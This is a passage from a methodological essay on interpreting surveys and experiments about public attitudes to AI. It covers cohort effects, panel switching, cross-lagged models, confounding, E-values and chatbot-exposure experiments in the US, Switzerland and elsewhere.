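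The gap between users and non-users provides another forecast. In the Annenberg survey of summer 2026, 54% of non-users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, 25 points more than among heavy users. Pew's figures for ChatGPT use rose from 18% of adults in 2023 to 44% in 2026, although the question changed in the last year. If taking up AI gave people the views of heavy users, this 26-point rise should have reduced negative opinion by about 6.5 points (0.26 × 25). Pew's concern question showed no fall. The forecast is rough because it combines two surveys and uses a gap from the end of the period, but its failure is still some evidence that taking up AI does not give people the views of heavy users.

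One likely reason for it is that people who already like AI tend to try it first. Suppose that nobody changes their mind and that use spreads from the keenest people to the next keenest:

| | Users | Concerned users | Concerned non-users | Concerned, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18% | 30% | 57% | 52% |
| 2026 | 44% | 40% | 61% | 52% |

Suppose the people who start using AI between two surveys are more concerned than the early users but less concerned than those who still don't use it. Their switch raises the share of concerned people among both users and non-users, even though no one's attitude has changed.

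Something similar may have happened in the Annenberg panel. Between spring and summer 2026, the share of non-users who expected a negative impact rose from 46% to 54%, while among light users it fell from 47% to 40%. But the share of people who had not used AI in the past month also rose, from 16% to 21%, so the groups contained different people. The 8-point rise among non-users is also within its margin of error of about 12 points.

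A party difference found in one survey can reverse within two years. Pew Research Center found that in 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. By February 2026, the figures were 61% and 74%. The presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, and respondents may have been judging whoever was in charge.

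### Age, period and cohort

Researchers distinguish three sources of such differences. An age effect comes from growing older, a cohort effect from belonging to a particular generation, and a period effect from events that reach everyone at about the same time. A survey from one date can't separate age from cohort. Suppose that:

concern = a × age + c × year of birth

Suppose concern changes by a points with each year a person ages and by c points with each later year of birth. In 2023, a person's year of birth was 2023 minus their age, give or take a year, so concern rises by a − c points for each extra year of age. The oldest group was about 50 years older than the youngest and 19 points more concerned, which makes a − c about 0.38. People may become more concerned by 0.38 points a year as they age, or each birth year may be 0.38 points less concerned than the one before. Any other values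 of a and c with the same difference fit equally well.

More survey dates help less than one might expect. They add a period effect, p:

concern = a × age + p × survey year + c × year of birth

Because the year of birth is the survey year minus age, this is the same as:

concern = (a − c) × age + (p + c) × survey year

The data determine the two expressions in brackets, but there are three unknowns, so many explanations can fit a steady trend. Following the same people over time doesn't remove the problem.

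Abrupt changes are easier to interpret. Between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group. Nobody aged by more than eight months in that time, and few people entered or left the adult population, so the rise was almost entirely a period effect.

The changes since 2023 are harder to explain, because concern rose among the young and fell among people aged 50 to 64. An event that moved everyone by the same amount could not have done this. New adults can't account for the rise among the young either, because only about a quarter of the under-30s in 2026 had been too young for the 2023 survey. If the share who were more concerned than excited had stayed at 42% among the rest, it would have had to be about 94% among the newcomers. Events probably affected the generations differently, but the surveys don't show which events.

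### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues compare two surveys of Swiss adults, one of 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and one of 1,488 in July and August 2023. Respondents in both surveys said how acceptable it would be for AI to make seven kinds of decision, such as approving a loan, diagnosing a patient or releasing a prisoner, and how much control humans should have.

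| Answer, averaged over the seven decisions | 2022 (%) | 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Not acceptable at all | 23.9 | 30.1 |
| Definitely acceptable | 13.1 | 10.5 |
| Only a human should decide | 18.0 | 25.5 |
| AI alone can decide | 7.9 | 6.7 |

The abstract gives the main results, rounded, as rises from 23% to 30% and from 18% to 26%. It describes the first pair of figures as a proportion of respondents, but both pairs are averages across decisions, so the same person could reject AI for releasing prisoners and accept it for detecting fake news.

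The changes are probably real. Even if each person had judged only one decision, the 6-point rise in "not acceptable at all" would have a margin of error of about 4 points, assuming a design effect of 1.5. The survey company set the same quotas for age, gender and language region both times, and its weights also covered education and political orientation. Both questionnaires defined "AI" as systems in use today and their obvious further developments, which should have limited changes in what people pictured but can't have prevented them.

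It is much less certain that the boom in generative AI caused the change. Acceptance may have been falling for years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A steady decline and a sudden drop would look the same in two surveys 17 months apart, and a third survey from 2020 or 2021 would have helped to distinguish them. A comparison group that had missed the boom would also have helped, but only 3.6% of the 2023 respondents had never heard of ChatGPT. Other events may have mattered too. For instance, the collapse of the bank Credit Suisse in March 2023 could have affected views on loan decisions.

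Pew's American data strengthen the evidence from timing, because concern jumped in a shorter period that began about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch. Attitudes moving the same way in two countries at about the same time is some evidence for a common cause. Baumann and colleagues mostly write that the boom "is associated with" lower acceptance, and they acknowledge that their study doesn't clarify the causal mechanisms.

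The claim that the boom widened social gaps is weaker. In a regression on acceptance averaged across decisions, people with university degrees scored 0.04 points higher than people with other advanced education in 2022, and 0.15 points higher in 2023. Only the 2023 gap is statistically significant, but the increase of 0.11 points has a standard error of 0.09, so it could easily be due to chance. To show that a gap widened, researchers have to test the change itself, not just whether each year's gap is significant. Claims about gaps on particular decisions, such as the gender gap on medical diagnosis, need the same test.

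### Switching that cancels out

A stable average can hide large changes. According to Pew, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly in both 2024 and 2026, but the share fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. Repeated cross-sections can reveal such changes if the analyst looks at the right groups. Measuring gross change, the total number of people who changed their answers, requires panel data.

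The Annenberg Public Policy Center publishes average changes for the 1,241 people who answered in both spring and summer 2026, with a 95% interval for each. These intervals can be used to estimate how many people switched views. For a view that a person either holds or doesn't, the change is +1, 0 or −1, so the variance of the changes is close to the share who switched. The share expecting a negative impact from AI fell by 1.4 points among these people. The interval for the change runs from −5.1 to +2.3, which gives a standard error of 1.9 points. If the survey's overall design effect of 1.67 applies, the variance is 1,241 × 0.019² / 1.67, or about 0.27, which means that roughly 27% of people switched.

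The same calculation for opposition to new data centres in people's own area gives a similar amount of switching, but most of it went one way:

| View | Took it up | Dropped it | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a negative impact on the US | 13% | 14% | −1.4 points |
| Opposes new data centres nearby | 19% | 7% | +12.5 points |

People's switches between views of AI's impact cancelled out, so error in their answers can explain them, and few people may really have changed their minds. Such error can't easily explain why nearly three times as many people started opposing data centres as stopped in only four months. This is some of the best evidence of changing opinion in the surveys discussed here.

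Linking each person's answers also makes the comparison more precise. For Annenberg's data centre question, treating the two full samples as independent gives an interval 9.7 points wide, while following individuals narrows it to 7.1 points.

### Within people and between people

Panel data also distinguish two relationships that a single survey mixes together. Suppose that three people report how many days a week they use AI and how worried they are about it on a scale from 0 to 10:

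| Person | Days of use, first date | Worry, first date | Days of use, second date | Worry, second date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 8 | 4 |

At each date, the between-person relationship is negative, as people who use AI more are less worried (a correlation of −0.89). But the within-person relationship is positive, as people 1 and 3 become more worried when they use AI more, and person 2 becomes less worried when using it less.

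Both relationships can hold at once if enthusiasts use AI more often and anyone who uses it more sees more of its mistakes. A company needs the between-person relationship to know who its customers are, but it needs evidence about change within people to judge whether they will worry less once they use its product more. In this example, more use would not reduce their worry.

### Cross-lagged models

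Researchers with panel data often want to know which attitude changes first. A cross-lagged model predicts each later answer from both earlier ones:

later worry = a × earlier worry + b × earlier use

later use = c × earlier use + d × earlier worry

If earlier AI use strongly predicts later worry, but earlier worry barely predicts later use, researchers tend to conclude that use affects worry and not the reverse. The main objection is that both estimates mix how use and worry are related within one person over time with how they are related across different people.

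Suppose that everyone has a permanent level of worry and a permanent level of use, that the two levels correlate at −0.5, and that neither affects the other. If both questions have a reliability of 0.64, each correlates at 0.64 with itself at the later date, and worry and use correlate at −0.32, whether measured at the same date or at different dates. The standardized coefficient is then:

b = (−0.32 + 0.32 × 0.64) / (1 − 0.32²) = −0.13

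By symmetry, d is also −0.13. In a panel like Annenberg's, each coefficient would be more than four times its standard error in size. A researcher could report that use and worry reduce each other, although neither ever changes. Earlier use helps predict later worry only because a single answer measures the permanent level of worry imperfectly.

The usual repair is the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, the subject of Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*. It splits each answer into three parts:

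answer = average at that date + person's stable level + temporary deviation

The model estimates b and d only from the deviations. In the example, the deviations are pure error and unrelated to one another, so both coefficients come out at about zero. The ordinary form of the model needs at least three dates, so Annenberg's two rounds are not enough. Two dates don't provide enough information to separate a stable level from a deviation that lasts.

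Comparing each person's answers across surveys removes the influence of anything that stays constant about that person, but not of things that change. If losing a job makes someone both use AI more and worry about it more, the added worry may look like an effect of using AI. Surveys four months apart will also probably miss short-lived changes, such as a news story changing someone's mind for a week.

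The model also needs many respondents. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) followed 24 people over repeated sessions with an AI system and tested 20 possible effects among five measures of the relationship. It gave each person a separate intercept, which also removes stable differences between people, and notes that the full random-intercept model would need a larger sample. Separate intercepts bias the estimates when each person has only a few sessions, because a person's average includes the errors from those same sessions.

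### Who stays in a panel

People who leave a panel may differ from those who stay. Suppose half of 1,000 people are concerned about AI in the first round, and 90% of the concerned people and 80% of the others return for the second. Of the 850 who return, 53% were concerned at the start, so concern appears to have risen even if nobody has changed their mind. An attrition weight corrects this by dividing each person's survey weight by their estimated chance of returning. The concerned people's weights are multiplied by 1 / 0.9 and the others' by 1 / 0.8, which restores the original 50%.

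Pew used a different method in 2024 for 4,527 registered voters who had answered surveys in both April and August. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2024), it adjusted for each person's chance of being invited, then weighted the group to match the usual population benchmarks. This adjusts for attrition related to traits such as age and education, but the people who returned may still have held different opinions in the first round from the full first-round sample. An analyst can check by comparing the two groups' weighted first-round answers. Neither method corrects for people leaving because their opinions changed after the first round.

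Attrition is a small problem for Annenberg, which kept 93% of its respondents. Even if the average change among the missing 7% differed by 20 points from the change among the rest, the estimate would be off by only 1.4 points.

The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's panel ran for six rounds, enough for a random-intercept model, but selection is a bigger concern. *AI Trends_Wave6*, the institute's questionnaire for the last round, shows that participants came from the online platform Prolific and had to use AI already or be open to using it. The institute raised the payment each round and added a $10 bonus for completing all six. These incentives probably reduced attrition, but the panel can't show how opinion develops among people who refuse to use AI, and anyone who comes to reject it may drop out.

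### Belief graphs as forecasts

If edges in a dependency graph show how attitudes influence one another, a graph drawn from one survey should help predict what changes by the next. Researchers have tested this for political attitudes, with mixed results, but there appears to be no published test for attitudes to AI. Rafe and Das looked for their Wave 152 questions in three earlier Pew surveys. Six of the eight items in their graphs did not appear often enough, and they concluded that the data could not support a formal longitudinal model.

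A good test would check whether the graph predicts changes in answers, and does so better than a model in which one general attitude moves all the answers together. Finding the same edges in a second survey is not enough, because the same graph would reappear, apart from sampling error, if nobody had changed their mind. Showing that an answer predicts later answers to neighbouring questions is not enough either. In the cross-lagged example, earlier use predicted later worry although neither affected the other.

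The Annenberg panel could provide a modest test, because opposition to data centres rose quickly, by 12.5 points. Suppose a graph from the spring round had an arrow from this opposition to expecting a negative impact from AI, and opponents were 40 points more likely to expect one. If opposition influenced expectations by that much, its rise should have increased negative expectations by about 5 points. The measured change was −1.4 points, and the interval from −5.1 to +2.3 excludes a rise of 5. This would be evidence against the arrow, unless other events had improved people's expectations over the same months. It would not be evidence against an arrow in the opposite direction, since opposition could have risen for reasons unrelated to people's general view of AI, such as electricity prices.

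## Judging claims about what causes an attitude

Suppose a campaigner finds in a survey that people who distrust AI are much more likely than others to support regulating it, and concludes that making people distrust AI would raise support for regulation. The people who already distrust AI have their own reasons, which may also have led them to support regulation. A campaign would create distrust in people who lack those reasons, so it might not raise their support for regulation.

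### Distrust that exists and distrust that someone creates

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that keeps the two apart. P(Y | X) is the probability of supporting regulation (Y) among people who distrust AI (X). P(Y | do X) is the probability of supporting it if something made everyone distrust AI. The two can be far apart, as in this invented population of 1,000:

| Distrusts big companies | Distrusts AI | People | Support regulation | Share |
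|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| Yes | No | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| No | Yes | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| No | No | 400 | 160 | 40% |

Of the 500 people who distrust AI, 370 (74%) support regulation, compared with 230 of the other 500 (46%), a gap of 28 points. But four-fifths of the people who distrust AI also distrust big companies, and people who distrust big companies are more likely to support regulation whatever they think of AI. Among people with the same view of big companies, the gap is only 10 points.

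Both probabilities use the shares in the last column, but they average them differently. With z for a person's view of big companies:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, z) × P(z | X) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.74

P(Y | do X) = Σ P(Y | X, z) × P(z) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65

The first line averages over the people who already distrust AI. The second averages over the whole population, because the campaign would reach everyone. If something made everyone trust AI instead, support would be 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 55%. Making everyone distrust AI rather than trust it would therefore raise support by 10 points, about a third of the gap in the survey.

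Even the 10-point figure depends on the assumption that distrust affects support for regulation and not the reverse. People who want AI regulated may distrust it because it is unregulated. That explanation fits the same table, and if it is correct, creating distrust would leave support at its current 60%.

The effect may also depend on how the campaign creates distrust. A story about chatbots getting facts wrong and a story about a company hiding a safety failure could lower trust by the same amount but have different effects on support for regulation. A causal claim is easier to test if it specifies the action used to change trust.

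### Does using AI make people favour it?

A common claim is that people come to like AI by using it. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that "behaviour drives trust", because frequent users among its 115 respondents trusted ChatGPT more. The Annenberg data, which come from a much better sample, fit the same claim: 54% of non-users were negative about AI's impact, compared with 29% of heavy users. To estimate a causal effect from such a gap, an analyst has to know whether the use or the attitude came first, measure everything that affects both, and have a sample in which taking part didn't depend on people's answers.

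A single-wave survey leaves it uncertain whether people used AI before they formed their opinion of it. Even if the survey asks about use in the past month and opinions today, the opinion may be years older than the use. Panel data help establish the order. For example, *ChatGPT use reduces uncertainty on healthcare AI* links trying ChatGPT to fewer "don't know" answers in a later wave.

Surveys also don't usually measure everything that could cause people both to use AI and to like it, such as curiosity about technology, an office job or enthusiastic friends. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* uses a regression to predict support for slowing down or banning some AI from trust and perceived risk. The regression controls for gender, political orientation, race, income, education and exposure to AI and news about it, but not for general attitude to new technology. Adding controls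 can also make an estimate worse. If people who distrust AI avoid it, and avoiding it makes them more supportive of a ban, then holding exposure fixed removes part of the effect of distrust.

Selection can also produce such a gap if users who like AI are more willing than anyone else to answer the survey. The false link between civic duty and keenness on technology in the earlier example arose in the same way.

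### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Analysts rarely know whether they have measured every common cause, but they can work out how strong a missing one would have to be to explain the result. This is a sensitivity analysis. The statisticians Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed a simple version in 2017, the E-value:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

RR is the ratio of the two shares. In the Annenberg survey it is 54 / 29, or 1.86, which gives an E-value of 3.1. To account for the whole gap, a hidden trait would have to be about 3.1 times as common among non-users as among heavy users, and make people about 3.1 times as likely to expect a negative impact. If either ratio were smaller, the other would have to be larger. At the low end of the gap's margin of error, the E-value is roughly 2.3.

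Unease about new technology could be such a trait. Suppose that 85% of non-users and 22.5% of heavy users are uneasy, and that 60% of uneasy people and 20% of others expect a negative impact. This would produce the 54% among non-users and the 29% among heavy users even if use had no effect.

Whether associations that strong are plausible is a matter of judgement. The demographic differences in Pew's 2026 survey were much smaller than threefold. Democrats were only 1.14 times as likely as Republicans to be more concerned than excited about AI, and the most concerned age group was 1.26 times as likely as the least concerned. But unease about technology is so close in meaning to expecting harm from AI that people who feel it could easily be three times as likely to expect harm. An E-value of 3 is therefore less reassuring for an attitude than for a disease. The E-value also covers only hidden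 common causes, so a result with a high E-value can still be wrong because the causation runs the other way or because the people who answered were unrepresentative.

### When trust is said to carry the effect

Some claims describe a chain, such as "knowledge of AI raises support for using it by raising trust". Trust is then a mediator, and researchers usually estimate the effect that passes through it, called the indirect effect, by multiplying the effect of knowledge on trust by the effect of trust on support.

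Suppose that in a single survey, with all three answers on the same scale, knowledge and trust correlate at 0.3, trust and support at 0.5, and knowledge and support at 0.15. A regression of support on the other two gives trust a coefficient of 0.5 and knowledge a coefficient of zero. The indirect effect of knowledge on support through trust is 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15, so knowledge appears to affect support only through trust.

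The same correlations would appear if trust led people both to learn about AI and to support it, in which case teaching them more about AI would not change their support. Support could also come first, since a graph estimated from one survey often doesn't show which way its arrows point. Cremaschi and colleagues nonetheless write that awareness of regulation "is driven by information-seeking behavior".

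Randomly assigning people to learn about AI settles only the first link, the effect of learning on trust. Suppose that a course raises trust by 0.3, but neither the course nor trust affects support for AI. General optimism raises both trust and support, so within each group people who trust AI more also support it more, with a coefficient of 0.5. The standard calculation then gives an indirect effect of 0.15 and a direct effect of −0.15, although neither effect exists. The analyst may wrongly conclude that the course raised support through trust and lowered it in some other way.

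Changing the mediator itself is a better test of what causes an attitude. PsyPost's *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds* describes a study in which researchers gave 3,049 Americans and Canadians a scenario about a company adopting generative AI and varied the stated probability that its workforce would benefit. If women are warier of AI because they react more strongly to risk, the difference between men and women should shrink as the stated probability rises.

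### Nanotechnology and the people who had heard of it

The claim about AI use has a precedent. In the 2000s, surveys found that few Americans knew much about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms, and that those who did tended to favour it. This led to the forecast that support would grow with awareness, which *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) calls the "familiarity hypothesis".

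Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, an earlier account of the same research, tested the forecast on 1,862 US adults in December 2006. About 1,500 read only a short definition. Among them, 81% of those who had already heard "some" or "a lot" about nanotechnology said its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the others. A random group of about 350 also read a paragraph on its benefits and another on its risks. The scores below run from 1 to 4, and a higher score means a more favourable view:

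| | Definition only | With both paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |

If information had produced the favourable views, reading the paragraphs should have brought unfamiliar people's scores closer to those of familiar people. But unfamiliar people averaged 2.51 whether or not they read the paragraphs, while familiar people who had read only the definition averaged 3.23. Assuming a standard deviation of 0.9 and a design effect of 1.5, the margin of error on the difference between the two unfamiliar groups is about 0.14, so the paragraphs closed at most a fifth of the gap. Two paragraphs are much less than years of reading, but their effect was so small that the forecast looks doubtful.

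Two groups changed in opposite directions, which the average does not show. Individualists, who dislike restraints on private choices and markets, became more favourable, and communitarians became less so. Braman and colleagues say this "strongly confirmed" that information divides people by cultural outlook. That seems too confident, because the difference between the two groups' changes was significant at the 5% level only in a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A similar comparison, between people who favour social hierarchy and people who favour equality, reached only the 10% level.

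The evidence that familiarity with nanotechnology and a favourable view of it share a cause is more convincing. Individualists and people with more education were more likely to have heard of nanotechnology. People familiar with it were also less worried about mad cow disease, private gun ownership and pornography. Reading about nanotechnology can't plausibly make anyone less worried about mad cow disease, so something else about these people must explain at least part of the pattern.

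Any survey of AI attitudes could include the same check by asking about a few unrelated risks. If AI users are less worried about those too, the analyst has good reason to doubt that using AI fully explains their favourable view of it.

### Nuclear power and the link between risk and benefit

In surveys about technology, people who see large benefits tend to see small risks. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues proposed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000) that people judge both by how they feel about the technology. If so, information about one should also change how people judge the other.

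In one experiment, 213 students in Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each student then read texts that described either high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits, and rated the technologies again. A text about nuclear power's good safety record lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised its average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not mention benefits.

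When a text changed the rating it was meant to change, the other rating moved in the predicted direction only 45% of the time. It moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time and otherwise stayed the same.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. On average, the rating that the text did not address changed as follows:

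| Text | Rating of | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risks | Benefits | Fall | −1.01 |
| Low risks | Benefits | Rise | +0.74 |
| High benefits | Risks | Fall | −0.62 |
| Low benefits | Risks | Rise | −0.14 |

The last prediction failed. But people may shift their answers because someone asks them twice, and comparing two randomly assigned groups cancels out any such shift. The high-benefit text lowered risk ratings by 0.48 points more than the low-benefit text did, as the theory predicts. The two risk texts produced a difference of 1.75 points in benefit ratings. Beliefs about risks therefore seem to affect judgements of benefits more than beliefs about benefits affect judgements of risks. A correlation could not have shown this, because it is the same in both directions.

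The experiments don't establish that feelings are the mechanism. Efendic and colleagues found that people whose first rating changed more also changed their second rating more, and a mediation analysis gave a clear indirect effect. But they caution that a purely cognitive explanation could produce the same results. Attentive readers may also have changed both ratings more, which could create an indirect effect even if the first change didn't cause the second.

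Finucane and colleagues also found that the correlation between perceived risk and benefit is more negative when people have less time to answer. They asked 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 technologies and activities, and gave half of the students about five seconds for each rating. The average correlation across students was −0.37 in the group with the time limit and −0.12 in the other group. The groups were small, but the correlation was more negative under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items. Part of the link between the perceived risks and benefits of AI may therefore come from people rushing through an online questionnaire.

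### Assigning people to use a chatbot

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, tested by experiment whether using AI changes people's attitudes to it. In July 2023, they gave three reading and writing tasks to 1,041 working-age adults in the UK who had ChatGPT accounts. They encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Immediately afterwards, the ChatGPT group was 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want government limits on it. This was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted before collecting the data, which was that using AI would make people more negative.

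These effects are much smaller than the 25-point gap between non-users and heavy users in the Annenberg survey. The questions and countries differ, and half an hour is a short exposure, but much of the survey gap probably reflects who chooses to use AI. The experiment also helps explain why American opinion did not improve as more people took up AI. If starting to use AI makes people 8 points more favourable, a 26-point rise in the share of people who use it would improve overall opinion by only about 2 points, which other events could easily hide.

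Even the 5 to 10 points may not last. People in the ChatGPT group also placed themselves further to the left politically. Haslberger and colleagues think the tasks are unlikely to have changed anyone's ideology, and suggest that people adjusted this answer to fit the support for social programmes they had just expressed. Opinions about AI that people give minutes after using it may be equally temporary.

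Other experiments suggest that using one system changes views of that system more than views of AI in general. *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) found that a short conversation with a chatbot made people less afraid of it and of familiar uses such as medicine, but left their hopes for AI's effect on society unchanged. The experiment had only 220 participants. If they were split evenly between groups, it would often have missed an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, so the result is weak evidence that those hopes stayed the same.

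How people use the chatbot also matters. Flaßhoff, Anicker and Marcinkowski (2025), in *Use matters*, gave participants three 20-minute laboratory sessions with ChatGPT. Acceptance of AI rose, particularly among those who explored ChatGPT with guidance instead of using it to get something done.

King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes an experiment on another kind of experience, being managed by AI. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv had either an algorithm or a person assign tasks to more than 1,500 online workers. Those managed by the algorithm were less satisfied and performed worse, but their views on using AI for public decisions, such as where to send police patrols, did not change. The effect of "exposure to AI" therefore depends on the kind of exposure, which a survey question about how often people use AI can't show.

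### Telling people about risks and jobs

The same experiment also tested the effect of information. Some workers classified mostly positive comments about AI from experts, some classified mostly negative ones, and others classified comments about fashion. Four to seven days later, an apparently unrelated employer asked for their opinions. Workers who had read the positive comments were 12 points more likely than the fashion group to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction, and those who had read the negative comments were 8 points less likely. Views on using AI for parole barely changed. People who started out sceptical also responded to the positive comments, unlike the communitarians in the nanotechnology experiment.

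Warnings about jobs have had less effect on what people want governments to do. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a survey of 2,440 US adults, which ScienceBlog dates to March 2024. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some respondents that AI capable of transforming work might arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave others no date. Taken together, the forecasts made people somewhat more worried about losing jobs to automation, but did not change support for retraining or a universal basic income.

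This seems to contradict earlier surveys. Haslberger and colleagues reviewed studies of automation and found that most link greater exposure to job risk with greater support for redistribution. But the experiment may have been unable to detect the effect this link implies. If the forecasts raised worry by 0.1 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of worry raises support for a policy by 0.2, support would rise by only 0.02. With 2,440 people in four equal groups, the researchers would usually have missed any effect below 0.13. The result shows that a forecast is a poor way to change policy preferences, but it is weak evidence about how fear of losing one's own job would affect them.

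A before-and-after survey can produce much larger changes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the existential risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and discussion at Harvard. The event probably changed some minds, but the study had no comparison group, and the audience had chosen to attend. People who are asked the same question twice may also change their answers to seem open-minded, which is why Braman and colleagues avoided doing so.

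There is less evidence for claims about AI literacy. In *Ingredients of "a confusing cocktail"* (2026), a survey of 981 US adults, people with higher scientific literacy had more negative views of AI. Trust in AI companies and science was the strongest predictor of positive views. To find out whether teaching people about AI makes them more negative about it, researchers would have to assign the teaching at random and then measure people's opinions of AI.

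*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two randomized experiments, with 1,992 and 1,216 participants. They talked to a chatbot that tried to change their attitudes or beliefs, and some first read a warning. The warnings weakened the chatbot's influence by about 46%. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to protect voters, but the experiments measured resistance to a chatbot's arguments, which is not the same as dislike of AI.

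### From an experiment to a country

Random assignment makes the groups in an experiment comparable with each other, but not representative of a wider population. In the nanotechnology study, the paragraphs raised individualists' scores by 0.11 points and lowered communitarians' by 0.16. The average effect would be about 0.06 points in a sample of 80% individualists and 20% communitarians, and about −0.11 points if those proportions were reversed. The Oregon students, the online workers and the British adults with ChatGPT accounts may each differ from the public in ways that change the effect.

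An experiment also gets people's attention in a way that ordinary life seldom does. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which 3,160 people used a chatbot platform. For eight weeks, some had a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved other participants' views by 0.36. If half the public supports a policy and opinions follow a normal curve, the first shift would raise support to about 51% and the second to about 64%.

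The setting explains only part of the tenfold difference. The covert chatbot had to hide its purpose and wait for an opening, while the open one could concentrate on persuading, and the researchers measured its effect in the same survey. Still, 0.36 would be a badly wrong forecast of how chatbots affect opinion in daily life.

Researchers can make the outcome more realistic too. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) ran a survey experiment on AI and automation with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and recorded both what they said and whether they signed real petitions on Change.org. Signing a petition takes little effort, but it is harder to dismiss than a tick on a scale. Effects that build up slowly require longer experiments. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) assigned 89 people to use a chatbot for five weeks while 60 others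 continued as usual. That is closer to ordinary use, but groups of this size would often miss an effect smaller than half a standard deviation.

Results about AI also go out of date. Several experiments published in 2025 took place in 2023, when many participants had barely used a chatbot. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* warns that people may see more risk to their own jobs as companies adopt more powerful systems, which could change the effects Haslberger and colleagues found.

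### Experiments that nobody planned

Sometimes events divide people almost at random, without a researcher. Suppose that a firm with 10,000 employees has 5,000 licences for an AI system and awards them by lottery. Afterwards, 70% of the winners and 30% of the losers use AI every week, and 52% of the winners and 48% of the losers favour it. Comparing users with non-users would bring back the problem of who chooses to use AI, so the analyst compares winners with losers:

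effect of use = difference in opinion / difference in use = (0.52 − 0.48) / (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.10

Use therefore makes people 10 points more favourable, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The estimate applies only to employees whose use depended on winning. It also assumes that a licence affects opinion only through use. If losers resent the technology because they missed out, the estimate overstates the effect.

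Such a natural experiment covers months of real work instead of half an hour of set tasks, and participants don't have to know that anyone is studying their attitudes. But the researcher has to argue that the division was as good as random.

That argument is harder to make when an event separates whole countries. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in April 2023, after an order from the data protection authority. Suppose that concern about AI had risen from 40% to 46% in Italy over those weeks and from 41% to 44% in Spain. Subtracting Spain's rise from Italy's gives an effect of 3 points, provided that concern would otherwise have risen equally in both countries. But the ban was also news, and reading that a regulator had acted against ChatGPT may have made Italians more worried, whether or not they had used it. Even this comparison would require a survey that had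 asked the same question in both countries before the ban.

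## Stating the findings and using them in policy

A careful analysis can still mislead if the sentence reporting it is stronger than the evidence supports. Many readers see only that sentence, in a headline, press release or abstract.

### Six published sentences

In October, MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported that "Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation". In the survey behind the headline, which Harris ran for a research centre at Harvard, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. An agency can be strict or lenient, so this figure does not show that most voters wanted strong regulation.

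In June, 720 The Voice's *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation* (2026) reported that 68% of Americans supported a formal review process for advanced AI models. The radio station added that this consensus "reflects growing concerns about AI safety". One poll cannot show that concern has grown or that it led people to support review. Pew's general measure of concern was 52% both that month and in the summer of 2023, although worry about some specific harms had grown.

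The table gives corrected versions of these two sentences and four others. Of those four, one comes from Pew, one from the small study of trust in ChatGPT, and two from Cremaschi and colleagues, who drew the network of German attitudes.

| Kind of claim | Published sentence | Evidence | Corrected sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | "Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation" | One poll | In a poll published in October 2026, 74% of US voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. |
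| Pattern | Techno-optimism "plays a protective role against risk-based framing" | One telephone survey | In Germany in 2023, 15% of people who strongly agreed that AI will make life easier saw it mainly as a risk, compared with 66% of those who strongly disagreed. |
| Change | Americans "have grown more concerned about AI over time" | Six surveys | The share of US adults more concerned than excited rose from 38% to 52% between December 2022 and summer 2023, and has changed little since. |
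| Change and cause | Support for review "reflects growing concerns about AI safety" | One poll | In a poll reported in June 2026, 68% of Americans supported a formal review process for advanced AI models. |
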